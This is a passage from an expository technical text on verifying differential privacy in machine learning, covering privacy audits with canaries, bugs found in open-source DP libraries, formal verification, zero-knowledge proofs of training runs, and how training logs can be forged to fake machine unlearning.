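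The bound is loose partly because the theorem allows for procedures that reveal the same amount about every canary, as Anna's randomised survey answer does. DP-SGD reveals a lot about a few canaries and little about most. Declining to guess about doubtful canaries helps, but a yes-or-no guess still ignores how strong the evidence was. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the strength of each canary's signal. They get tighter bounds from one run by using the fact that the normalised sum of these signals is approximately Gaussian. Their method is for auditors who can see the training steps, so it does not help those who see only the finished model.

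### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

An attack needs a threshold above which it classifies an example as "in". Many auditors have tried a range of thresholds and reported the highest bound. Nasr and colleagues did this too, noting that such a bound is "technically not valid" but that the practice had become common. In one-run audits, the same problem arises when the auditor tries different numbers of guesses.

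The confidence level is valid only for a threshold that the auditor chose in advance. Trying many thresholds and reporting the best result makes the bound more likely to be too high by chance. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of models and calculate the bound on another, but this leaves fewer models for calculating the bound. The auditor can instead use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the thresholds. If the auditor with 400 true and 10 false positives had tried 20 thresholds, this correction would reduce the bound from 3.0 to about 2.7.

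Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, reanalysed earlier audits and found that the uncorrected bounds exceeded the provable ones up to four times more often than their stated confidence implied. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller.

The error had gone unnoticed because most audits are loose. If an audit reports a lower bound of 3 when it should report 2, the result still doesn't contradict a provable value of 8. As audits get tighter, the same inflation can lead an auditor to accuse a hospital that trained its model correctly. Dorseuil and colleagues fixed this with standard corrections for multiple comparisons, which auditors had been leaving out.

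### Canaries and the auditor's powers

A canary needs to leave a trace that the auditor can recognise, but it need not resemble a real patient's scan, because DP has to protect every possible record. Blank images and images with wrong labels work fairly well, because a model that was not trained on them is unlikely to predict the labels they were given. A technique called ClipBKD instead builds a canary along the direction in which the real data vary least, so that few other records affect the model in the same way.

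Auditors with more control can insert a gradient directly instead of a record. The strongest canary that Nasr and colleagues describe is a gradient with zeros everywhere except at one position, where it equals the clipping limit C. The auditor can then look for its effect at that position and largely ignore the rest of the training data. No real scan would produce such a gradient, but the privacy proof for DP-SGD covers it.

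The auditor's view of training matters just as much. In this literature, "white-box" usually means seeing every update during training, and "black-box" often means seeing only the final model, even if the auditor has its weights. In the sense used for AI audits generally, an auditor with the final weights already has white-box access. The following table describes what the auditor could actually do:

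| Source | Auditor's powers | Data | Provable ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Inserts a gradient, sees every update | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5.8 |
| Steinke and colleagues | Inserts gradients, sees every update, one training run | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Inserts an image, sees the final model | CIFAR-10 | 8 | About 1.6 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Inserts an image, chooses the starting weights, sees the final model | MNIST | 10 | 6.48 |
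| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | The same | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.96 |

The figure of 5.8 comes from the Clopper–Pearson limits. A Bayesian method gave 7.1 for the same setting, though Nasr and colleagues question whether its intervals mean the same thing. These results show that the privacy bound proved for DP-SGD is nearly exact against an attacker with all the powers the proof allows, although researchers had long hoped that it might be far too pessimistic.

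An auditor who sees every update can treat each training step as a separate observation, which is how Nasr and colleagues reduced the number of training runs from thousands to two. They bound the privacy loss of a single step and then calculate what it implies for the whole run. The audit takes little enough computation to use as a software test, which they showed by planting faults in programs with a stated ε of 1.27. When the program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, the new audit gave a lower bound above 35, while earlier methods gave less than 10. When the program added too little noise, the new audit detected the fault at a true ε of about 1.57, while earlier methods missed it even at 2.17. A step-by-step audit cannot detect mistakes in how the program selects its batches, because it assumes the selection is correct.

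Most outsiders see only the final model, and in that setting the gap between the two bounds was very wide for a long time. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, narrowed it by choosing the weights from which training starts, since DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights. They first trained a model, without privacy, on separate data of the same kind. That model already fitted ordinary records well, so their gradients were small and the canary's stood out. At ε = 10, the new method raised the lower bound from 3.41 to 6.48 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary starting weights.

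With training sets of only 1,000 records, Annamalai and De Cristofaro's bounds rose to 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. They obtained a bound of 8.30 when they took a model already trained on public images and privately trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. For each estimate, they trained 200 models and used the Gaussian formula with the threshold that gave the highest bound. They also put the whole dataset into every batch, which removes the random sampling that makes the Gaussian formula doubtful. Their results show that hiding the intermediate steps protects the canary less than earlier audits suggested. A stranger may not be able to attack the hospital's model equally well, however, because a stranger does not choose its starting weights.

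Nasr and colleagues also used a final-model audit to test whether clipping gradients provides some privacy without noise. They trained 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without, using clipping alone. At a clipping limit of 1, the lower bound on epsilon was 26.8. If a developer forgets to add the noise, the model therefore has essentially no privacy protection, even though an inspector would see clipping in the code.

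### Shuffled data and a guarantee for random sampling

The usual proof for DP-SGD covers independent random draws, known as Poisson sampling, but not the faster shuffling that Abadi and colleagues mention. Under Poisson sampling, Anna's scan might appear in three batches during one pass through the data, or in none, and this uncertainty helps protect her. Shuffling makes her scan appear exactly once in every pass. Developers who use shuffling often report the ε for Poisson sampling anyway.

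Annamalai, Balle and colleagues measured how much this substitution can matter in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. They began with a simplified procedure that adds up the numbers in each batch, adds noise to each total and publishes the results. The canary is +1 and every other record is −1, so the batch with the canary has an unusually high total. The auditor doesn't know which batch that is, so they consider every possible position, calculate how likely the published totals would be with and without the canary, and take the ratio. With 100 batches and a noise level σ of 1, the Poisson formula gives a guarantee of ε = 0.73, but the audit of the shuffled version gave a lower bound of 4.01.

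They then ran the simplified procedure with 101 combinations of noise level, batch count and number of passes from two earlier papers on private training. About two-thirds of the combinations showed a substantial gap. The largest gaps for four of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Type of data | ε claimed under Poisson sampling | Lower bound with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Text | 3.00 | 12.73 |
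| Persona-Chat | Text | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| Places-365 | Images | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The claim for MNLI corresponds to a factor e^ε of about 20, and the lower bound of 12.73 corresponds to a factor of more than 300,000. The lower bound comes from the simplified procedure, run with the published language model's settings and with all the other records chosen to make the canary conspicuous, not from an attack on the model itself. It shows that the Poisson proof cannot support the claim of ε = 3 for that procedure when the data are shuffled. It does not establish whether anyone could learn as much about a real sentence from the published model.

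In actual training runs with DP-SGD, the gap was smaller but still large. For a small network trained on pictures of clothing with a claimed ε of 1, the lower bound was 3.46. This auditor controlled the canary's gradient and the gradient of one other record in most batches. An auditor who controlled only the canary's gradient got bounds below the claimed ε and would have missed the gap. With batches of 1,000 records instead of 100, even the stronger auditor found only small gaps or none.

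Another test with a claimed ε of 1 revealed a violation with 10,000 trained models but not with 1,000, so an auditor with an ordinary budget could easily have approved the program.

Some programs do not even shuffle properly. When the whole dataset does not fit in memory, a program may shuffle the data only within a small buffer. In a test with a claimed ε of 0.1, full shuffling gave a lower bound of 0.09, consistent with the claim, but a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000 gave 0.29. Another variant forms the batches first and then shuffles their order, so the same records always stay together. This gave a lower bound of 1.00, ten times the claimed value. Annamalai and colleagues found this order of operations in about 290 files on GitHub, compared with 10,800 that used the usual order. Those files were for training without privacy, where the order does little harm, but developers often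 add DP to such programs.

The hospital can honestly claim a guarantee if it uses Poisson sampling or calculates ε with a proof that covers shuffling. The second option may require reporting a much larger ε, because no exact formula for shuffled DP-SGD is known yet.

### Text canaries and audits without canaries

The one-run method also suits language models. Random strings make good canaries because nothing else in the training data helps a model predict them. But a single copy may leave too little trace to detect, since membership attacks are weak against language models trained in a single pass, as Hayes and colleagues found. Repeating each string ten times would make it easier to detect, but the audit would then measure the privacy of ten records together. DP allows a much larger privacy loss for ten records than for one, so the auditor could not compare the result directly with the ε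 for a single record.

Canaries also require changing the training data, which may be impractical in a large production system. If the builder set aside a random part of the data before training, an auditor can compare the model's scores on that part with its scores on the training records. Dorseuil and colleagues call audits like this "zero-run" because they need no extra training. Some zero-run methods use newer data as the non-members and try to correct for the difference in dates. Blind attacks on membership benchmarks have shown how hard this correction is.

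Another option is available when the secret is a label and not the whole record. Suppose outsiders may know which scans the hospital used, but the diagnoses are confidential. Label DP is a guarantee that changing one diagnosis has little effect on the trained model. To audit it without touching the training data, the auditor relies on the fact that similar scans can have different diagnoses:

1. For each scan, draw a second diagnosis at random, using the probabilities that apply to patients with such a scan.
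2. Drop the scans for which the real and the drawn diagnosis are the same.
3. For each remaining scan, show the attack both diagnoses in random order, along with the trained model, and let it guess which one is real.

Without the model, the guess would be right half the time. Under pure label DP, the model can raise this probability to at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so the auditor can use the same binomial bound as in a one-run audit. This approach is called observational auditing because the auditor only observes variation that already exists in the data.

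The method requires the auditor to draw diagnoses with realistic probabilities in the first step. If the auditor draws rare diseases too often, an attack can do well by always choosing the more common diagnosis, and the audit will report a leak that does not exist. The auditor can check for this by running an attack that does not use the model. If that attack beats chance, the drawn diagnoses are not realistic enough.

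### What a bound near zero means

Suppose the hospital's audit gives a lower bound of 0.1 when the provable bound is 10. The true ε lies between them, and the hospital would like to believe it is close to 0.1. Modi and colleagues built a training method to produce this kind of gap between the bounds.

Their method adds a filter to DP-SGD. During training, the filter scores each record, usually by the largest entry in its gradient. A high score suggests that the record is unusual and that the model may be about to memorise it. After each pass through the data, the filter permanently removes the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

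Modi and colleagues show that the privacy proof still holds with the filter, although removing records based on the data could easily break such a proof. Each record's score depends only on that record and on the current model, which the noise already protects. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one contains Anna's scan, and the filter removes the top-scoring record from each. If Anna's scan has the highest score, the filter removes it from the first dataset and the next-highest record from the second, so the datasets still differ in only one record. The same reasoning applies after every pass, so the provable ε is the same with and without the filter.

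The audits, on the other hand, gave very different results. All the models in this table have a provable ε of 10, and each pair of bounds comes from audits with 400 models:

| Canary | Lower bound without filter | Lower bound with filter |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| MNIST, wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial image | 1.14 | 0.07 |

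The models lost little accuracy. In 24 of the 25 settings in the main experiment, it fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

One reading is that the filter provides real extra privacy that the proof cannot capture, because it removes the canary before the model can memorise and leak it. Several experiments support this. Modi and colleagues tested the filter, without DP, against an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels and had already broken HAMP, a defence that disguises the model's confidence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 28.5% of members under HAMP and 0.95% under the filter. The researchers also tried to design a canary image that would escape the filter, but the best versions lasted on average about 17 of the 100 passes before the filter removed them. Removing the outliers from MNIST also did not make the remaining records easy to detect, although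 removing vulnerable records had caused this problem in earlier work.

The other reading is that the audit is testing the wrong attacks. Modi and colleagues found an attack that exploits the filter. They inserted 500 gradients that pushed the model in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones that together pushed it equally hard in the opposite direction. Without the filter, the two groups largely cancelled out, and the lower bound was 4.43. The filter removed only the first group, leaving the second with nothing to cancel it, and the bound rose to 27.26. These figures measure the privacy of the whole group of canaries, so they do not contradict the provable ε of 10 for one record, but they show that the filter can increase a leak as well as reduce it.

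This attacker has to know the filter's settings and insert gradients directly. The researchers tried to produce the same effect with real inputs and failed. The first reading is therefore better supported for the hospital, which computes its own gradients and publishes only the final model. That conclusion is based only on known attacks, and someone may still find an input that has the same effect as the inserted gradients.

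The filter also makes the canary a poor stand-in for Anna. A blank scan is an obvious outlier, so the filter removes it and the audit returns zero. If Anna's scan is just ordinary enough to stay in the data, the audit has not tested her case. If her scan is unusual, the filter may protect her by discarding it, but the model may then work less well for patients like her. In one experiment, Modi and colleagues coloured the digits so that 5% of each class had a minority colour. The filter removed 21% to 28% of the minority images and less than 1% of the majority. When the minority was 0.5%, the filter removed all the minority images.

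A low bound can also come from the statistics alone. The figures in the table assume Gaussian curves and use the best threshold for each audit. Modi and colleagues recalculated them without the Gaussian assumption, setting aside half of the models to choose the threshold. The bound fell to 0.18 for the MNIST model without the filter at a provable ε of 10, and to zero for the simpler of the two CIFAR-10 models. By this stricter standard, 400 models were barely enough to detect a leak in ordinary DP-SGD, so a bound of zero for the filtered version is by itself weak evidence that it doesn't leak.

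An auditor can check whether a low bound is informative by running the same audit on a model that should fail it, such as one trained without the noise. If the bound is high for that model and low for the hospital's, the low bound is some evidence that the hospital's model is protected against the attack used in the audit. If both bounds are low, the audit could not have detected a leak.

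## Checking the code and the training run

An auditor who has the hospital's training code can look for faults in it directly instead of inferring them from attacks on finished models. This is usually faster, and it shows where the fault is. Outsiders who aren't allowed to see the data or the weights need methods that prove what a training run did without revealing either.

### Recording a run and replaying it

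The code in a differentially private program should behave the same whether or not a given person's record is in the data, except for a few routines called privacy primitives. Each primitive takes a quantity calculated from the data, such as a count or a sum of clipped gradients, and adds noise to it. The amount of noise has to match the quantity's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change it.

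Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, use this structure in a testing tool called Re:cord-play. The developer marks the primitives in the code and supplies two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. The tool then:

1. Runs the program on D and records each call to a primitive, including its settings, the quantity it received, its noisy output and the state of the random number generator.
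2. Runs the program on D′. At each call to a primitive, the tool notes the new quantity but returns the noisy output from the first run, and it resets the random number generator to match.
3. Reports a fault if the second run calls different primitives or uses different settings, or if a value that the developer marked as fixed has changed.
4. Compares the quantities that each primitive received in the two runs, and reports a fault if they differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

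In the second run, the rest of the program receives the same noisy outputs as in the first. If it behaves differently, private data must have reached it without having noise added.

Cebere and colleagues give the example of a program that counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise suited to a sensitivity of 1. If D has three records and D′ has four, the primitive receives 6 for D and 8 for D′. These differ by 2, so the program adds half as much noise as it should, and the true ε is 2 when the stated ε is 1.

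The test needs only two runs on a small invented dataset, such as a table of 200 records, so a developer can repeat it after every code change. It assumes that the primitives work correctly. A slower version, Re:cord-play-sample, drops this assumption. It runs each primitive many times on the two recorded quantities, estimates the privacy loss from the outputs, and combines the estimates into one ε. This takes far fewer samples than testing the output of the whole program, because each primitive is simple and the auditor knows how the program combines them.

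### Thirteen faults in twelve libraries

Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations. Their summary table marks only 12 faults, and one of those errs on the safe side. The accountant in SmartNoise SQL uses 1/δ where it should use the logarithm of 1/δ, so it reports a larger privacy loss than necessary.

Another fault, in SmartNoise's function for private covariance matrices, came from a single wrong variable name. A covariance matrix shows how measurements such as age and blood pressure vary together. The function limits every value to an allowed range and stores the result as `newdata`, but then calculates the covariance from `data`, which still holds the original values. The noise is sized for the limited values, so it is too small to hide an extreme one. If someone enters a patient's age as 4,500 by mistake, the published matrix reveals that the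 record was in the data.

Re:cord-play detected this when D′ contained a record with extreme values. With ordinary records, `data` and `newdata` would have been identical and the program would have passed.

Several other faults were just as small in the code:

- The logistic regression in Diffprivlib takes its list of possible classes from the training data. If Anna is the only patient with a certain disease, the model has a class for it only when her record is included.
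- MOSTLY AI's engine for synthetic data can apply two noisy procedures to the same column, each with the full ε, and count only one of them. The true loss is then 2ε.
- A formula in Synthcity sets the noise to zero when one setting equals the number of columns in the table.
- The Private-PGM library assumes too small a sensitivity in an algorithm called JAM. The original research code had the correct value, 4, so someone probably introduced the error when moving the code to the library.
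- Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, calculates its expected batch size from the exact number of training records. If that number is confidential, this reveals a little about whether Anna's record is included, though the effect matters only for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

Many libraries also mishandled invalid entries. A comparison with NaN, the computer's code for "not a number", is usually false. An instruction such as "if the value is above 100, change it to 100" therefore leaves NaN unchanged, and it can reach the output. Of the libraries that Cebere and colleagues tested for this, only Google's handled such entries correctly every time.

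The researchers stopped testing each program at its first fault, so each may have more. They reported their findings to the maintainers, so current versions may differ. They found nothing wrong in several other programs, including Google's clustering algorithm and TensorFlow Privacy. This is weak evidence that those programs are correct, because the tests cover only the datasets and code paths that someone tried. The developer also has to mark by hand which values should stay fixed, and may overlook one.

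### Proving that code is private

Formal verification aims to cover every dataset by deriving the guarantee from the program. Its most practical form restricts what a developer can write. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics offer vetted operations, each with a known effect on sensitivity, and track the total as the developer combines them. If the developer doubled a count, such a library would adjust the sensitivity.

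Some research languages go further and reject any program that they cannot prove private. Few teams use them, which Cebere and colleagues blame on the steep learning curve and the difficulty of connecting unfamiliar languages to existing data pipelines. Even the vetted libraries can require a team to rewrite much of its software. Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, add that mainstream languages lack the special type systems that many of the research languages rely on.

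Their own tool, FPLinko, works on ordinary C++ programs. It also addresses the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which most privacy proofs ignore. The proofs assume that noise can take any value, but a computer can represent only certain values. Suppose a program adds noise to a count that is either 0 or 1. Some results may be possible only if the count was 0. If one of them appears, an observer knows the count, and the privacy guarantee fails for every ε. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that this flaw affected all four general-purpose privacy libraries he examined.

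FPLinko calculates the exact probability of every possible output. Susag and Hsu used it to test a textbook program that adds Laplace noise, a common alternative to Gaussian noise, with a stated ε of 1. In every experiment, the tool found an output that one of the two counts could produce and the other could not. It also proved a guarantee for Mironov's replacement, which rounds results to an evenly spaced grid that does not depend on the data. For a target ε of 1, the proven value was 1.06.

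Each check took between a few seconds and 45 minutes, but only because the programs used 16-bit numbers, for which the standard method of random sampling has 2,048 possible results. The usual 64-bit numbers give about four trillion times as many, which is too many to check exhaustively. Susag and Hsu believe that their findings also hold for 64-bit programs.

de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, avoid the problem by generating noise with exact whole-number arithmetic. Their library, SampCert, contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The proofs cover the basic rules for combining private steps and the programs that generate Laplace and Gaussian noise. Amazon Web Services uses these programs in its differential privacy service, so formal verification has reached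 commercial use, at least for the small pieces on which everything else depends.

A complete training procedure is harder to verify. Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, gives a machine-checked guarantee for training with clipped gradients, Gaussian noise and Poisson sampling, but has not yet formalised the tight bound used to calculate the ε values that developers usually report. For Abadi and colleagues' run of 10,000 steps, Sato's formula would give an ε of about 37, compared with their 1.26. Part of the difference arises because Sato uses a stricter comparison, between datasets that differ by replacing one record with another.

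Sato's algorithm also differs from standard DP-SGD in that it adds noise separately to each example's gradient rather than once to the sum. If a batch is empty, DP-SGD still adds noise, but Sato's version adds none, so an observer can see that nothing changed. Sato uses this case as a counterexample to the tight bound for very small datasets. The counterexample is correct for Sato's algorithm but does not apply to standard DP-SGD. Even when a theorem is machine-checked, someone still has to compare it with the code that people run.

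Automation may reduce the effort. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes research software built with language models, including a tool that checks a program against six definitions of differential privacy. If the tool finds a violation, it writes the smallest change to the code that restores the guarantee.

### Letting others vouch for a result

Teams that do not use formal methods can still ask other people to check their work. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, made such checks part of a public leaderboard for image classifiers trained with differential privacy. These entries need more checking than those on an ordinary leaderboard, where reproducing the score is enough. A mistake in the privacy proof could put an entry at the top, because a method that adds too little noise will tend to be more accurate.

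Every entry starts as unverified. Anyone can then submit a change to the project's public code repository stating that they reproduced the result and believe the privacy proof is correct. Mokhtari and colleagues also want entries to name the privacy accountant and any public data used for pretraining, because a tighter accountant can make an old method look like an improvement. They fix ε at 1, 3, 5 or 8 so nobody has to decide whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better than 95% at ε = 2.

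Unlike reproducing an accuracy score, which is a measurement, accepting a proof is a judgement whose value depends on who makes it. It also matters whether the guarantee covers a single record or a whole person. CheXpert, one of the two medical datasets that Mokhtari and colleagues recommend, has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient, so an ε calculated for single X-rays overstates the protection for a whole patient.

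### Proving a training run without revealing it

The hospital can publish its code, but it may not be allowed to show its scans to an outside auditor and may want to keep the weights secret. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines two cryptographic tools that can help.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The hospital combines a file m with a random string ρ and publishes the result:

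com = Commit(m; ρ)

Nobody can work out m from com, and the hospital cannot later claim that com came from a different file. The hospital can commit to its training data and weights this way.

A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the auditor that the committed files satisfy a stated condition, without revealing anything else about the files. An honest hospital can always complete the proof if the condition holds, while a dishonest hospital has almost no chance of completing it if the condition is false.

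To prove a training run, the condition is that the committed model really came from the committed data. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) writes this as

M = T(D, J)

where T is a public training algorithm with its settings, D is the training data, J is the randomness used in training, and M is the finished model. The auditor receives commitments to D, J and M, together with a proof, and either accepts or rejects it. *zkDL* (2023) applies the same approach to deep learning, with commitments to the data, the labels and the starting weights.

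The randomness J is especially important in private training, because a hospital that chose J alone could pick values that make the noise almost zero, and an auditor who knew J could calculate the noise and subtract it. Confidential-DPproof, a system for proving that a model was trained with DP-SGD, therefore uses a protocol that generates an unbiased random seed, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains. The hospital then proves that it carried out the clipping, the noise and the updates correctly. The auditor gets a certified ε for the committed model without seeing the scans or the weights.

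Later accounts agree that Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours even for a small model, but they disagree about the task. The survey just mentioned describes a model with 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a logistic regression on MNIST that used features from another model. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) adds that the proof is so large that the two parties have to exchange messages throughout and send a lot of data.

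The proof takes so much work mostly because it covers nearly every calculation in the training run. Bell and colleagues developed a method that checks much less. It works for convex models, such as logistic regression, whose loss is shaped like a bowl. Finding the bottom may take many steps, but checking that a point is at the bottom takes only one measurement of the slope, which is close to zero there.

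Their algorithm divides the n training records into groups of n/2, n/4, n/8 and so on. For each group, the hospital finds weights that nearly minimise the loss, adds noise to them, and starts the next group from the result. An extra term in the loss penalises large moves away from the starting point, which limits how much any one record can change the result. The auditor checks one gradient per record and one set of noise values per group, which for 60,000 records means 60,000 gradients and 16 sets of noise values. Ten ordinary passes through the same data would require checking 600,000 gradients.

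On a problem the size of MNIST, verification took 3 hours on a laptop processor, compared with about 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof. The training itself may need more computation, but this adds little to the total because the hospital can train on unencrypted data outside the proof. The method also limits how far a dishonest hospital can raise δ above the stated value. The increase is at most proportional to the chance that the auditor detects the cheating and stops.

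Training most neural networks is not a convex problem, so the hospital could not use this method to train one from scratch. It could use a public network to turn each scan into a list of numbers and then train only a final layer on those lists, which is a convex problem. Whether the result is accurate enough depends on how well the public network handles medical images.

These proofs are worthwhile when the auditor does not trust the hospital. Bell and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a dishonest provider can offer a training service that passes every black-box audit but has no privacy guarantee. *PAC to the Future* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to PAC privacy, an alternative to differential privacy.

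A certificate also has to apply to the model that patients and clinics use. Luck and colleagues describe how the hospital can reuse its commitment to show this. With each answer from the app, the hospital sends a short proof that the committed model produced that answer, so the hospital cannot pass the audit with one model and deploy another.

### Spot checks and secure hardware

The hospital could also let an auditor repeat part of the training. In a proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the batches and settings. The auditor picks some of the intervals, repeats the training in each one from its starting weights, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones. Repeating 1% of the steps takes about 1% of the original computation. A related system, VeriML, reduces the computation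 needed for zero-knowledge proofs by checking only some rounds of training.

The same code gives slightly different numbers on different processors, so the auditor has to allow a margin of error when comparing results. Later researchers showed that forged logs can pass such checks.

Spot checks also work poorly for differential privacy. To repeat a noisy step, the auditor needs the scans in the batch and the exact noise, which the hospital wants to protect. Spot checks can also miss a rare fault. If the hospital left out the noise in one step out of 10,000, an auditor who repeated a random 1% of the steps would have a 99% chance of missing that step.

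A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, avoids these problems. The hospital and the auditor first agree on the training code. The processor loads the code into protected memory, calculates a short fingerprint of it (a hash), and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. The hospital supplies encrypted scans and receives the trained weights with the signed fingerprint. The auditor compares this fingerprint with that of the agreed code.

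The processor runs the program normally, without having to prove each calculation, so this approach can handle much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs can. But *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that everyone has to trust the hardware or a third party. Anyone who extracted the signing key could produce records of training runs that never happened. The hospital or its cloud provider physically holds the machine, so the party being audited may also be the one best able to tamper with it.

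The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Committed data, agreed settings, unbiased random seed | Committed model with a proof of its ε | About 100 hours for a small image classifier | The cryptography, the privacy analysis, the data |
| Method of Bell and colleagues | Committed data, agreed settings | The same, for convex models only | 3 hours on a laptop at MNIST scale | The same |
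| Proof of learning | Data, saved weights, training log | Agreement or disagreement on the repeated steps | In proportion to the share of steps repeated | The steps that nobody repeated, the privacy analysis, the data |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted data, agreed code | Weights with a signed record of the code | An ordinary training run plus some overhead | The manufacturer, the machine's physical security, the privacy analysis, the data |

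### What a valid proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that the agreed algorithm turned the committed data into the committed weights but, as Cebere and colleagues point out, not that the algorithm is as private as its designers believe. If the agreed algorithm shuffles the data but reports the ε for Poisson sampling, the proof will still confirm that the hospital followed it. Similarly, if the auditor had accepted SmartNoise's covariance function as the agreed algorithm, a valid proof would confirm that the program ran the function as written, including its use of the wrong variable. Somebody therefore has to check the privacy analysis before the proof can support a privacy claim.

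The proof also does not show that the committed data are real patient records. To check a claim about accuracy, though, the auditor can largely avoid relying on the hospital's data. Luck and colleagues recommend that the developer commit to the model before the auditor draws the test examples, so that the developer cannot tailor the model to them. With 10,000 fresh examples, the auditor has less than a 0.1% chance of accepting a model whose true error rate is more than four percentage points above the target.

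This remedy does not work for private training, because the hospital must supply the training data. Luck and colleagues show that a provider who controls the data can obtain a valid certificate for a model that protects people much less than the certificate implies.

One proposal is for each patient to sign their own record with a personal cryptographic key. The hospital would then prove that every training record carries a valid signature from a different person. Nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently, and every patient would need a key. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* instead assumes a trusted source that authenticates the data. For the hospital, this might be a scanner that signs each image as it takes it, although the auditor would then have to trust the scanner.

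Even if the data is genuine, the auditor also needs to check the starting weights. DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights that do not depend on the private data. If the hospital first trained a model on the same scans without noise, then started the private run from that model's weights, the finished model could reveal patients' records even if every step of the private run were correct. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the hospital to start from a published model that was not trained on its patients' data, or from random weights generated with the shared seed.

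## Verifying that data has been removed from a model

Suppose Anna withdraws her consent and asks the hospital to delete her scans. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, includes a right to be forgotten. The hospital can erase her files quickly, but training used those files to adjust the model's weights, and erasing the files does not reverse the adjustments. Researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model.

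### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning removes all influence of the deleted data. The simplest way is to train a new model from scratch without Anna's scans. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, state the standard as

w′ ~ A(D \ D_f)

Here A is the randomised training procedure, D is the dataset, D_f is the data to forget, and w′ is the model after unlearning. The formula means that w′ must have the same probability distribution as a model trained only on the remaining data. Because training is random, w′ need not match any particular retrained model.

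A method called SISA reduces the computation needed for retraining. The hospital could divide a million scans into 20 groups, train a separate model on each group of 50,000, and combine their predictions. If all of Anna's scans are in one group, the hospital only has to retrain that group's model to remove them. The hospital must choose this design before it trains anything.

Approximate unlearning edits the existing model. The result only has to be close to a retrained model, either in its weights or in its behaviour on inputs related to the deleted data. One method records how each example changed the weights during training and later subtracts the changes that came from Anna's scans. Some of her influence remains, because later training steps started from weights that her scans had already altered. To remove data from a language model, developers often train it further to make the original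 answers less likely. Ivan Habernal pointed out in the talk reported by RC Trust that such interventions can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere, including its safety.

### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's weights cannot prove that a record was removed, because training with and without the record can produce the same weights.

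In ordinary training, each step depends on the data only through the average gradient of the batch, so two different batches with the same average change the weights in the same way. A dishonest hospital could use this to forge its training log, which lists the weights at each step and the batch that produced the next ones. For every step that used Anna's scan, the hospital looks for a substitute batch B′ without it such that

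‖w_next − g(w, B′)‖ ≤ τ

Here w and w_next are the recorded weights before and after the step, g(w, B′) is the weights that the substitute batch would produce, and τ is the error that the auditor tolerates. The hospital changes the batches in the log but not the weights. In the forged log, the original model appears never to have trained on Anna's scans.

Large batches make forgery easier, because their averages all lie close to the overall mean. If b is the batch size and σ² is the variance of the updates from single records, then

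Pr[a batch's update is at least τ from the mean] ≤ σ²/(bτ²)

With σ = 1, τ = 0.1 and batches of 10,000, this probability is at most 1%. Two batches that are both within τ of the mean are within 2τ of each other, so one can replace the other.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network trained on the MNIST digits. They formed many random batches without the record to be deleted and kept the one whose update came closest to the logged weights. With batches of 1,000, the error was about 10^−6. It stayed below 10^−4 even when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images.

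If a model counts as "unlearned" whenever training without Anna's data could have produced its weights, the hospital could therefore meet the definition by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it used, much as differential privacy is a property of a procedure rather than its output.

### How well forgery works

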